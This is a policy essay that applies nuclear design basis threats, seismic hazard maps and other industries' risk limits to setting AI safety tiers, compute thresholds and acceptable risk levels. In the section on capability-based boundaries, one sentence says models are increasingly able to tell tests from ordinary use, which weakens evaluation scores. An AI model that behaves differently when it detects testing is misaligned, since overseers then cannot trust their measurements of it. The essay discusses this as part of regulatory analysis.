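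The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the description sets the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. A 2005 law requires the NRC to hold exercises at each plant at least once every three years. In these exercises, a mock force tries to break in and simulate damage to key safety equipment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (2021) explains in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* how a government should write such a description. Officials begin with intelligence about real adversaries and drop those who lack either the ability to cause unacceptable harm or both the motive and the intention to do so. They may not drop an adversary just because the plant's existing security would stop it. They group the remaining adversaries into types,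 each of which should describe a believable attacker rather than combine the worst features of them all. Then they adjust the types for policy reasons and adapt them to each site.

When officials adjust the assumed attacker's abilities for policy reasons, caution tends to raise them and concern about cost may lower them. The government takes the main responsibility for any attacker above the chosen level. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that a revision of the threat American nuclear plants must defend against covered attacks by land, water and the internet, but not by air. The attacks of September 2001 had already shown that terrorists could use aircraft, so this was a decision about what a plant operator must be able to handle.

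AI tiers could work the same way. The lowest might assume an amateur attacker with $1,000 and a week to spend, the next a criminal group with $1 million, and the highest a government agency. Developers would have to show that their safeguards hold against the attacker for their tier, and independent testers would play that attacker at regular intervals.

Some companies already do part of this. Several AI companies include models of cyberattackers in their risk management, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then assesses whether a model would substantially contribute to one. Google DeepMind links protection against theft to the likely thieves, in passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety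 Frameworks* (2025). It recommends security level 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, because well-resourced states might want them. It recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt that level. This condition makes sense if thieves can choose the least protected company.

The description's main weakness is that defenders prepare for the attacker in it and may neglect others. According to a commentary in TIME, work on AI and weapons focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and much less on other scenarios. A design basis threat also leaves the remaining risk unstated. If officials set the level at a criminal group with $1 million, the public learns nothing about how often a richer group will attack.

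The NRC publishes only a general description of the attackers and, according to its 2005 proposal, keeps their specific characteristics in documents closed to the public. An AI regulator could likewise publish the tiers and keep the exact tests secret. This would stop attackers from preparing attacks just beyond what the tests cover, but outsiders could not check whether the tests were demanding enough. Brown and Cox add that information can deter attackers. In their example with two plans, an attacker who can research both has a 28% chance of finding that neither will work, and in that case gives up. This is a reason to publish evidence of strong defences and withhold information about weak ones.

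A regulator can require defences against a specified attacker for some risks and use probabilities for others. Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. For AI, a design basis threat suits rare attacks by capable groups, because there is no usable rate for them. Fraud and ransomware are common enough that a regulator can estimate their probabilities by counting incidents.

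### How often people misuse AI

Counting misuse requires reports of it, and most of these come from AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, or about two a month. They included propaganda operations, scams and hacking groups. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, and that Iranian hackers used them most. The hackers mostly used Gemini to save time on research and coding, and Google saw no sign that it gave them new abilities.

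Later cases were more serious. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work, attacking about 30 targets and getting into a few of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective over the following two years.

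By August 2026 the range of users had widened. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites cases in which individuals used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks.

These reports are good evidence of who misuses AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. A company counts only the misuse it detects and publishes only some of those cases, and nobody counts the misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

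The method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake might also help estimate how many criminal groups use a model. Biologists catch and mark some fish, return them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a company finds 40 criminal groups using its model in a year, police separately find 25, and 10 groups are on both lists. The police found a quarter of the company's groups. If they were equally likely to find any other group, their 25 are also a quarter of the total, so the total is about 100. The true number is probably higher, because careless groups are more likely to be on both lists.

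If companies and police shared their lists, this could produce a usable estimate of the number of attempts at fraud, extortion and some kinds of hacking. It would not work for biological attacks, because both lists would be nearly empty.

### Staying just below a line

Companies, like attackers, can respond to a tier boundary, and they have a financial reason to. Suppose the upper tier's duties cost $5 million a year, and a developer expects to earn an extra $3 million a year by training with 10% more compute. If the extra compute would put its model in the upper tier, the developer is better off not using it. A developer that expected to earn an extra $300 million a year would use it anyway.

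French employment law adds several duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that the number of firms drops sharply at exactly that size, with firms bunched just below it. But Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found much less bunching in payroll records than in firms' own declarations. Many of the firms had apparently changed what they reported rather than how many people they employed.

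Banks also adjust to how regulators measure them. American law became stricter in 2010 for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter still for those with more than $50 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks close to those thresholds changed their behaviour, including by growing more slowly. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found that some of the world's largest banks shrank their balance sheets at the end of the year, when regulators measured their importance to the financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed in 2024 to use averages over the year instead of year-end values.

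Even under seismic codes, an owner can sometimes plan a building to avoid a stricter category. The owner can't reduce the shaking at the site, but a school that plans for 250 people in a building instead of 260 may keep the building out of Risk Category III.

So far there is no clear evidence of bunching by AI developers. Most of 2026's Claude models stayed within California's threshold, but more efficient training is a likelier explanation than deliberate avoidance. Many of the models were well below the threshold, whereas a company avoiding it would have reason to stop just short. Bunching is also more probable among smaller developers, for whom compliance costs more relative to what they earn.

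If developers bunch just below a threshold, the risk estimates will be wrong as well as the tiers. An analyst might estimate the danger of models just below the threshold from models built before it existed. Once it exists, developers who stop there have a strong incentive to improve their models in ways the rule does not count, so the new models will be more dangerous than old ones with the same compute.

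### Counting compute

French firms could adjust their reported number of employees even though an employee is fairly easy to define. Training compute leaves more room for interpretation. A developer has to decide which experiments count toward the final model, whether to include a partner company's work, and how to treat training text that another model generated.

The last of these can change the total enormously. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. A smaller model with 70 billion parameters then trains on that text, which takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training the large model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the small model's compute is one of the following.

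| What the developer counts | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Training the small model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, plus writing the text | 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, plus training the large model | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Only the last total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting only the final training run is clearly too lenient, but counting everything is too strict in some cases, since thousands of small models may learn from one large one.

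Regulators have started to settle such questions. California's compute count already covers the later stages of training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should include compute that contributes to a model's abilities, such as compute used to generate training text. A company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties under these guidelines if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

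More precise definitions help, but developers will look for the next gap. The Commission's power to move a model below the line into the upper tier is a better protection, because a developer cannot be sure that stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations will keep its model out. The duties could also increase gradually with training compute, as the required strength of a frame increases with the hazard in seismic codes, so that a developer saves little by stopping at any particular point.

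Capability-based boundaries have similar problems, since a developer can avoid training a model on the skills a test covers or run the test under the conditions where the model scores lowest. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, which makes their scores less reliable for estimating risk.

Spot checks would catch some false reports, but would deter them only if the penalties were large. If a false report saves a developer $5 million and inspectors catch one in five such reports, the fine has to exceed $25 million for cheating to lose money on average. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so at the same detection rate the expected fine for one violation would be at most $200,000, although a company that depends on public trust might fear the publicity more.

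## Choosing an acceptable probability and drawing the tier boundaries

Suppose analysts allow for changing rates and attackers who adapt, and estimate that an AI model adds 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years. They can't assign the model to a tier until someone decides how much added risk is acceptable. Engineers made this decision for buildings when they settled on a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, and regulators have made it for aircraft, reactors and dams.

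### Numerical limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries, including the first two in this table.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US airliners | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
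| US Bureau of Reclamation dams | Failure of the dam | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Ordinary US buildings | Collapse in an earthquake | About 1 in 5,000 a year |

The aviation limit applies to each kind of failure separately, and regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million flight-hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner's systems could cause a serious accident in about 100 ways and gave each an equal share of that rate, one per billion flight-hours.

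The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, has a second guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year. A dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people therefore needs a yearly chance of failure below one in a million. Dutch nuclear rules are stricter about large accidents. They limit the chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 10⁻⁵ / N² a year, which is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths and one in 10 million for 100 deaths.

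Limits for the same number of deaths also vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a chance of one in a million a year, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations accept one in 100 billion. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits.

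Applying an existing limit to AI would be difficult. Under the Dutch formula, an event that kills 50 people, roughly SB 53's level, may have a probability of at most one in 2.5 million a year. The low end of Righetti's 90% range for the probability of an epidemic started with AI's help is 0.15% a year, nearly 4,000 times higher. His figure covers the whole world and the Dutch limit covers one plant, but if his figure were divided among a few hundred models, each model's share would still exceed the limit. A limit that strict would probably put every capable model in the top tier, because nobody could show that a model met it.

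### Deterministic caps near active faults

American seismic codes set a target of a 1% chance of collapse for ordinary buildings, but they do not apply it everywhere. Near very active faults, mostly in coastal California, the maps cap the design shaking. The cap is deterministic, meaning engineers calculate it from a chosen earthquake without considering how often that earthquake happens. They take a large earthquake on a nearby fault and find the level of shaking it has a 16% chance of exceeding. If this is lower than the shaking they would design for to meet the 1% target, they use the lower value, although the cap cannot fall below 1.5 g for low, stiff buildings.

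In *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017) calculated the effect of capping on the 2015 maps. Between 11 and 12 million people lived in the capped areas, where the chance of collapse was typically 2% to 3% in 50 years and reached 9.5% in places. The return period of the mapped shaking fell as low as 181 years.

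The caps date from 1997. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019), engineers in the West favoured a return period of about 500 years, while those in the central and eastern states needed about 2,000 years to allow for a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811 and 1812. They compromised on 2,475 years for the whole country, with caps where western engineers thought the result excessive.

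Their objection was that a long return period near a busy fault means designing for freakishly strong shaking. If a fault has a large earthquake every T years, and the design shaking has a return period of R years, the share of those earthquakes that stay below the design level is roughly

1 − T / R

For a fault that ruptures every 250 years, a return period of 2,500 years covers 90% of the ruptures. In Memphis, where large earthquakes are rarer, a return period of 2,475 years covers only about 70% of them.

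Defenders of the caps can therefore argue that a capped building in California, designed for shaking that 84% of large earthquakes on the nearby fault would not exceed, is better protected against the next large earthquake than one in Memphis. But it will face such earthquakes more often, so it is more likely to collapse within 50 years. Engineers can equalise the two buildings' risk per earthquake or per year, but not both. An AI regulator would have the same choice between limiting an attacker's chance of success per attempt and limiting the number of successes per year.

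### How Project 17 kept the target and the caps

Project 17 was a committee of engineers that worked from 2015 to 2018 on the rules for the 2020 seismic maps. It considered two ways to remove the caps.

One option was to accept slightly more risk everywhere. With a return period of about 1,250 years, the chance of collapse would be about 1.5% in 50 years across the country, and California would need no caps. But the committee found it unacceptable that, in Charleston and New York, shaking from the earthquake that dominates the local hazard would have about a 50% chance of exceeding the mapped level for low buildings.

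The other option was to keep the 1% target for most of the country and state a higher one near active faults. In the version by Luco and colleagues, the target rises with the hazard to about 3%. The new design values would be within 20% of the old ones for more than 90% of the people in capped areas, but 20% to 70% higher along parts of the San Andreas Fault.

At a 2017 workshop, engineers, building officials and others discussed the options in three groups. Together, they voted 32 to 14 to eliminate the caps, with 16 not voting. But they voted 30 to 19 against accepting weaker design shaking in the mid-South and East, which the first option would have caused.

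The committee kept both the 1% target and the caps, over the objections of some members. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) reports that neither proposal entered the 2020 recommendations, although an accompanying document describes them. The committee was not willing to specify a higher risk near faults, so it rejected a written target of 3% and kept a procedure that had produced risks of up to 9.5%. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, the committee preferred to leave the risk near faults as "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process".

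Legislators who regulate AI may feel the same reluctance. Few politicians would want to sign a law that accepts a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, but a law that lets companies release powerful models also accepts some chance of one.

### Boundaries between design categories

Project 17 also dealt with the boundaries between Seismic Design Categories. It was concerned that their locations kept changing, and it did not derive new cut-offs from collapse risk. Each new hazard model raised the mapped shaking in some places and lowered it in others, sometimes reversing an earlier change. As a result, parts of the Memphis, St. Louis and Charleston areas moved between categories, and builders had to learn different rules. Some local governments skipped an edition of the code, hoping the next would restore the milder requirements.

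The committee considered averaging the values from several editions to smooth out the changes, but another reform to the maps made this impractical. It recommended a separate map of categories that assumes a standard soil. The disadvantage is that some buildings on firm ground face stricter rules than their sites justify, while some on soft ground face milder ones. Before each new edition, a code committee would review any boundary that had shifted, and could leave it in place if the change was within the uncertainty of the hazard model.

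An AI regulator might want the same power, so that a developer near a boundary does not gain and lose duties every few months. But estimates of AI risk are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Almost any shift would fall within that uncertainty, so a regulator who followed the seismic rule might never move a boundary.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend risk thresholds for AI, but would not rely on them alone. A company can apply a risk threshold directly, by estimating each model's risk before release and comparing the estimate with the threshold. A company or regulator can also apply it indirectly, by working out which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. Testers then use those capabilities as capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals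 indirectly when they consider new requirements for all plants.

The main advantage of a risk threshold is that it limits harm directly. Compute and capability are only proxies for harm, so thresholds based on them may restrict harmless models. Measuring risks in a common unit also lets a company be equally strict about different dangers. Otherwise, its biology threshold might correspond to one added catastrophe in 1,000 years and its cyber threshold to one in 20 years, without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

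Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the biggest drawback. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest asking different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can control the total estimate. This would reduce bias, but assessors working separately cannot easily allow for errors in the same direction at every stage. In the ransomware example, such errors more than doubled the average rate.

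Because AI has so many uses, Koessler and colleagues would restrict the limit to certain harms, such as large-scale harm from a single event with no other company as an intermediary between the developer and the harm. Choosing the limit also means putting a value on human lives and future generations, and deciding how cautious to be. These judgements are hard, but companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

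They advise using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. Companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter, because tests of capability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. As a check, companies would also compare a model's estimated risk directly with the limit. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

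This approach sensibly combines capability thresholds with risk estimates, both of which are imperfect, but it has a large loophole. A company may keep a capability threshold that is too lenient by its own risk estimates if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable. For the next few years, every company will have good reason to doubt its estimates. A regulator could narrow the loophole by requiring an outside reviewer to approve each exception.

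Experts have not settled how binding a risk threshold should be. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to score statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions scored 1.22 on average, but a strict rule against deploying any model above the threshold scored exactly 0. Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds scored 0.54 overall, with an average of −0.08 among private-sector respondents and 0.70 among everyone else.

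Schuett also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and the survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of threshold than for showing that experts want them.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared mix fixed requirements and probability estimates in different proportions. A nuclear plant's designers must show that the reactor can survive a major break in a coolant pipe even if a safety system also fails, however unlikely that combination is. They then estimate the probabilities of thousands of other accident sequences. Airliners must also meet fixed requirements, such as being able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off.

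Banks rely more on probabilities. For example, they estimate the loss they should exceed on only 5% of days, but regulators also test whether banks would survive a specified severe recession. Cybersecurity analysts often score the severity of a known flaw without estimating how likely attackers are to use it. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight is the strictest. Its inspectors accept only verifiable evidence, which rules out estimated probabilities. Engineers use probabilities selectively, for new hazards such as lithium-ion batteries.

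Nuclear plants must meet fixed requirements on top of the protection set by probabilities. Near Californian faults, caps replace the probabilistic value with a lower one, which reduces protection. The nuclear approach suits AI better. For instance, a regulator could require every model in the upper tiers to have a verified means of shutdown, even if the developer estimates that nobody will need it.

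Touzet and colleagues would go further and require proof that the most severe harms from AI cannot happen. They accept that nobody can prove this for current models, which developers train on data instead of designing part by part, and they call for research into AI that engineers can verify. But even the older industries do not reduce the probability of disaster to zero. Passing the coolant test shows only that a reactor is safe against one kind of accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict from fixed scenarios.

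### Deriving tiers from a limit

An invented example shows how a limit on risk could produce tiers. Attackers make 20 serious attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and without an AI model each has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives an average of 0.02 successes a year. The regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 successes a year, or one every 100 years. Analysts estimate an attempt's chance of success with help from each of four models of rising ability, before any safeguards.

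If n is the yearly number of attempts, p₀ the chance of success without the model and p the chance with it, the model adds n(p − p₀) successes a year. To meet the limit L, safeguards must stop a share

s = 1 − L / (n(p − p₀))

of the added successes. A negative result means that the model meets the limit without safeguards. The table gives the results for 20 attempts a year and for 200.

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Successes added by 20 attempts | Share safeguards must stop | Successes added by 200 attempts | Share safeguards must stop |
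| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.12% | 0.004 | 0% | 0.04 | 75% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.2 | 95% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.08 | 87.5% | 0.8 | 98.75% |
| D | 2% | 0.38 | 97.4% | 3.8 | 99.7% |

To turn these requirements into tiers, the regulator needs to know what safeguards can achieve. Suppose tests show that a basic set stops 80% of added successes and a strict set stops 98%. Rearranging the formula gives the highest chance of success that each set can bring within the limit:

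p = p₀ + L / (n(1 − s))

With 20 attempts a year and no safeguards, this is 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15%. The other boundaries follow in the same way.

| Tier | Requirement | Chance of success, if 20 attempts | Chance of success, if 200 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No special safeguards | Up to 0.15% | Up to 0.105% |
| 2 | Basic safeguards | 0.15% to 0.35% | 0.105% to 0.125% |
| 3 | Strict safeguards | 0.35% to 2.6% | 0.125% to 0.35% |
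| 4 | No release until better safeguards exist | Above 2.6% | Above 0.35% |

With 20 attempts, model A is in tier 1, B is in tier 2, and C and D are in tier 3. With 200 attempts, all four move up a tier, and the developers of C and D cannot release them. The only difference between the two cases is the regulator's belief about the attackers.

The limit and the number of attempts enter the formula only as a ratio, so a tenfold error in one has the same effect as a tenfold change in the other. A new estimate of the number of attackers could therefore shift the tier boundaries as far as a legislature's decision to allow 0.001 rather than 0.01 added catastrophes a year.

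The example also assumes that the model does not attract new attackers. If B raised attempts from 20 to 30 a year, it would add 30 × 0.002 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.04 successes a year, twice as many as with 20 attempts. Its safeguards would have to stop 75% of them instead of 50%.

Safeguards may count for much less when a developer releases a model's weights, because users can remove them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises regulators to ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, both for this reason and because users could also get around almost all safeguards on closed models when the paper was published in early 2025. If no safeguards counted, a developer could openly release only models in tier 1. At 20 attempts a year, A would be the only one of the four that qualified.

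Developers would also need to know which tests to run. The regulator would have to convert each boundary from a chance of success into a test score, but there is still little evidence on how the two are related. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends a margin of safety. It suggests setting thresholds where a model "substantially" increases the danger, before the increase becomes severe, and for open models perhaps halfway to human expert level.

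### The mean or an upper estimate

A regulator who does not know whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200 needs a rule for handling the uncertainty. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the number is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 200. The median is 20, and the mean is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38. A cautious upper estimate, which the true number has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, is 200.

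With the mean, safeguards would have to stop 74% of the added successes from B, 93.4% from C and 98.6% from D. Model A would still need none. Only D would change tier, because the strict safeguards stop 98%, which is less than D would need. With the upper estimate, all four models would move to a higher tier.

Seismic codes use the mean, which is also practical for AI because a regulator can add the mean rates of several models and compare the sum with a limit on total risk. Adding the models' upper estimates would usually overstate the total, because the true rates are unlikely to all be that high.

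An upper estimate gives more protection against an irreversible mistake. It also gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence, since narrowing the range could move their model to a lower tier. If the confidence interval includes the limit, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises testers to collect a larger sample before deciding.

Analysts who want to be cautious should apply the caution once, to the final result. If they instead set each of five independent inputs to a value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the chance that all five exceed their values is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The final estimate would be far more pessimistic than they intended.

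The mean estimate seems the better choice for models that a developer can withdraw, because the regulator can correct a mistake. An upper estimate is easier to justify for open releases, which can't be withdrawn. Koessler and colleagues similarly favour a larger margin when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse.

### Benefits and the cost of safeguards

Greater benefits can justify a higher limit. Maritime regulators used company revenues to estimate aviation's economic benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect gains such as fundamental scientific discoveries.

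*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is stricter. It holds that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but accepts that regulators should weigh benefits against risks below that level. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when setting a limit, but often should not when applying it. This distinction removes much of the disagreement, because a legislature can consider the value of new medicines when it sets the limit without letting each developer argue that its own model is valuable enough to exceed that limit.

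The cost of safeguards matters too. Many industries follow Britain in using two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower limit needs no further action. Between the two, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

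Suppose a model falls between the two limits, and a filter would prevent an average of 0.004 catastrophes a year at an annual cost of $10 million. If each catastrophe causes $1 billion in damage, the filter prevents an average of $4 million in damage a year. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule would probably require it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The cost should include the filter's effect on legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers whose questions it blocks.

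Critics say the British rule is vague and can discourage innovation, but the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed liked it. They gave an upper limit a score of 1.25, a lower limit 0.91, and the rule for the risks in between 0.90. They gave a single limit for unacceptable risk −0.67.

### Who has the authority to choose

AI companies know the most about their models, but they also profit from a lenient limit while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators should ideally set the limit, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves it to each developer. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, letting companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Letting governments alone set them scored −0.42, and leaving them to panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08.

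Seismic codes separate the people who estimate the hazard from those who choose the acceptable risk. USGS staff did much of Project 17's technical work but had no vote. Most of the voting members were engineers from private practice, and two worked for the city of Seattle. Other committees then voted on their proposals. States and cities do not always adopt the resulting code. Some southeastern cities refused to adopt the maps introduced in 1997, arguing that the maps made them build for a lower risk than California did. That dispute helped bring about the uniform 1% target.

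An AI safety institute could similarly estimate the risk while a body answerable to the legislature chose the limit. Lawmakers could still choose badly, but this separation would make it harder for them to present a political choice as a technical finding. It would also reduce the pressure on analysts to produce a convenient number.

Local choice works less well for AI. A city that rejects a seismic code mainly endangers people in its own buildings, while a state that sets a lenient limit for AI exposes people all over the world, who may also be less able to recover. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that infrastructure damage a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic for a poorer one. International harmonisation of thresholds scored 1.14 in the survey by Schuett and colleagues.

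## Testing the probabilities and revising the tiers

AI safety tiers will be wrong if the estimated rates behind them are wrong, so a regulator needs a way to check those rates. Seismologists have made probabilistic hazard maps for about 40 years and still disagree about how well the maps work.

### The dispute after the Tohoku earthquake

In March 2011 an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck off the Tohoku coast of Japan, in an area rated relatively safe on the national hazard map. Official forecasts had put the largest possible earthquake there at magnitude 8.0, which would have released about a thirtieth of the energy. The seismologist Robert Geller pointed out that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck a place with a relatively low probability on the map. He and others concluded that Japan should discard the map and the methods behind it.

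Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, replied that the critics had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake. The map gave each place's chance of damaging shaking over the 30 years from January 2010, and most of the earthquakes on Geller's list happened before then. Deaths also depend on how many people live nearby and in what buildings, and most of the victims in 2011 drowned in the tsunami, which a map of shaking does not cover. The list is therefore a poor test of the map, but the maximum magnitude was still badly wrong.

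Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) argue in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* that nobody has validated PSHA by objective testing and that engineers everywhere should abandon it. They reject the assumption that earthquakes occur at a constant rate, because real earthquakes cluster. In a catalogue of 20,547 Italian earthquakes since 1981, a long quiet spell tended to mean a longer wait for the next earthquake, which would not happen if the rate were constant. They also object to deleting aftershocks from the catalogue, because a "mainshock" is then whatever the deletion rule leaves in.

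Musson, a supporter of the method, had written that a direct test at one site might take 100,000 years of observation, and that simulating those years from the model was the next best thing. Mulargia and colleagues call this circular, and they are right, since a simulation only repeats the model's assumptions. They also object to calling the results probabilities, because nothing in earthquake physics shows that earthquakes come from a random process like the roll of a die. This objection matters less, because a probability can be useful even if the process behind it isn't random in that way. For example, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is useful if it rains on about 30% of the days with that forecast.

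Console and colleagues (2018), in *Comments on ‘Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?’*, defended a study that the critics had attacked. It covered the Nankai–Tokai zone off southern Japan, which has an unusually long history of great earthquakes. The study had found that reasonable hazard estimates were possible without assuming that a fault keeps repeating the same "characteristic" earthquake. A simple simulation that let ruptures spread freely matched the historical pattern within 95% confidence bounds. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2018), in *Reply to comments by Console et al*, answered that the simulation used at least five parameters to fit six data points. A model that flexible could match many different histories, so the agreement is weak evidence for it. The exchange did little to strengthen or weaken the case for PSHA as a whole.

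### Why a single surprise proves little

On a map for a 2% chance in 50 years, shaking should exceed the mapped value at about one site in 50 over that time. Among 100 independent sites, the chance of at least one exceedance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Newspapers will cover that site and ignore the rest, so even a perfect map will regularly seem to fail.

Fifty years without an exceedance at a site is even weaker evidence for the map, because this has a 98% chance of happening if the map is right and a 90% chance if the true rate is five times higher.

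Tests therefore have to pool many sites. With 1,000 independent sites, there should be about 20 exceedances if the map is correct, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 11 or above 29. A count of 60 would refute the map. But one earthquake shakes many sites at once, so real sites are not independent. If the 1,000 sites fell into 20 groups of 50, and the sites within each group always shook together, a correct map would still imply a 67% chance of no exceedances and otherwise at least 50, so neither result would be strong evidence for or against the map.

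The choice of test sites also matters. In *Reality check* (2015), in the magazine Eos, Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza report that shaking exceeded the values on a global hazard map in all 88 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more between 1990 and 2009. They counted only places that one of these earthquakes had just hit, and left out every site where shaking had stayed within the mapped value. Selection may not explain the whole result, though. The map used a 475-year return period, so on a fault that has a large earthquake every 250 years, shaking should stay within the mapped value in nearly half of the ruptures. If many of the 88 earthquakes were on faults that active, some of them should not have exceeded the mapped values.

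### What pooled tests found

Stein, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*, describe tests that use all the sites with a record. For Italy, they compared the strongest known shaking between 217 BC and AD 2002 with a map for a 2,500-year return period. Shaking should have exceeded the mapped value at about 59% of sites in that time, but the recorded shaking was generally much lower. The mapped values may be too high, but Stein and colleagues think it more likely that the historical record is incomplete or understates the shaking.

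A study of Japan used a 510-year record of shaking to compare the national hazard map with a deliberately crude one that gives the whole country the same hazard. The national map had smaller errors at individual sites because it put strong shaking in roughly the right places. The crude map better predicted how often shaking would exceed the mapped level, because the national map predicted somewhat too much shaking. Blurring the national map over distances of up to about 100 kilometres reduced its errors, so some of its detail was probably spurious.

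The California Historical Intensity Mapping Project (2020) collected 162 years of shaking reports and also found weaker shaking than the hazard models predicted. These pooled tests suggest that maps overstate the hazard, the opposite of what most people concluded from Tohoku. The one-year maps for Oklahoma did better, and there were far more earthquakes to test them against.

An AI regulator should also use more than one measure to test its tiers. A set of tiers could predict the right total number of incidents but put the dangerous models in the wrong tiers, just as a hazard map can get the number of exceedances right by being much too high in some places and much too low in others.

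Researchers simulated 50-year earthquake histories for an imaginary region the size of Belgium, where they knew the true hazard, to find out how much of the mismatch could be chance. Shaking exceeded the levels on a correct 475-year map at about 10% of sites, as expected. With a short record, it is hard to tell whether a map is wrong or the mismatch is due to chance.

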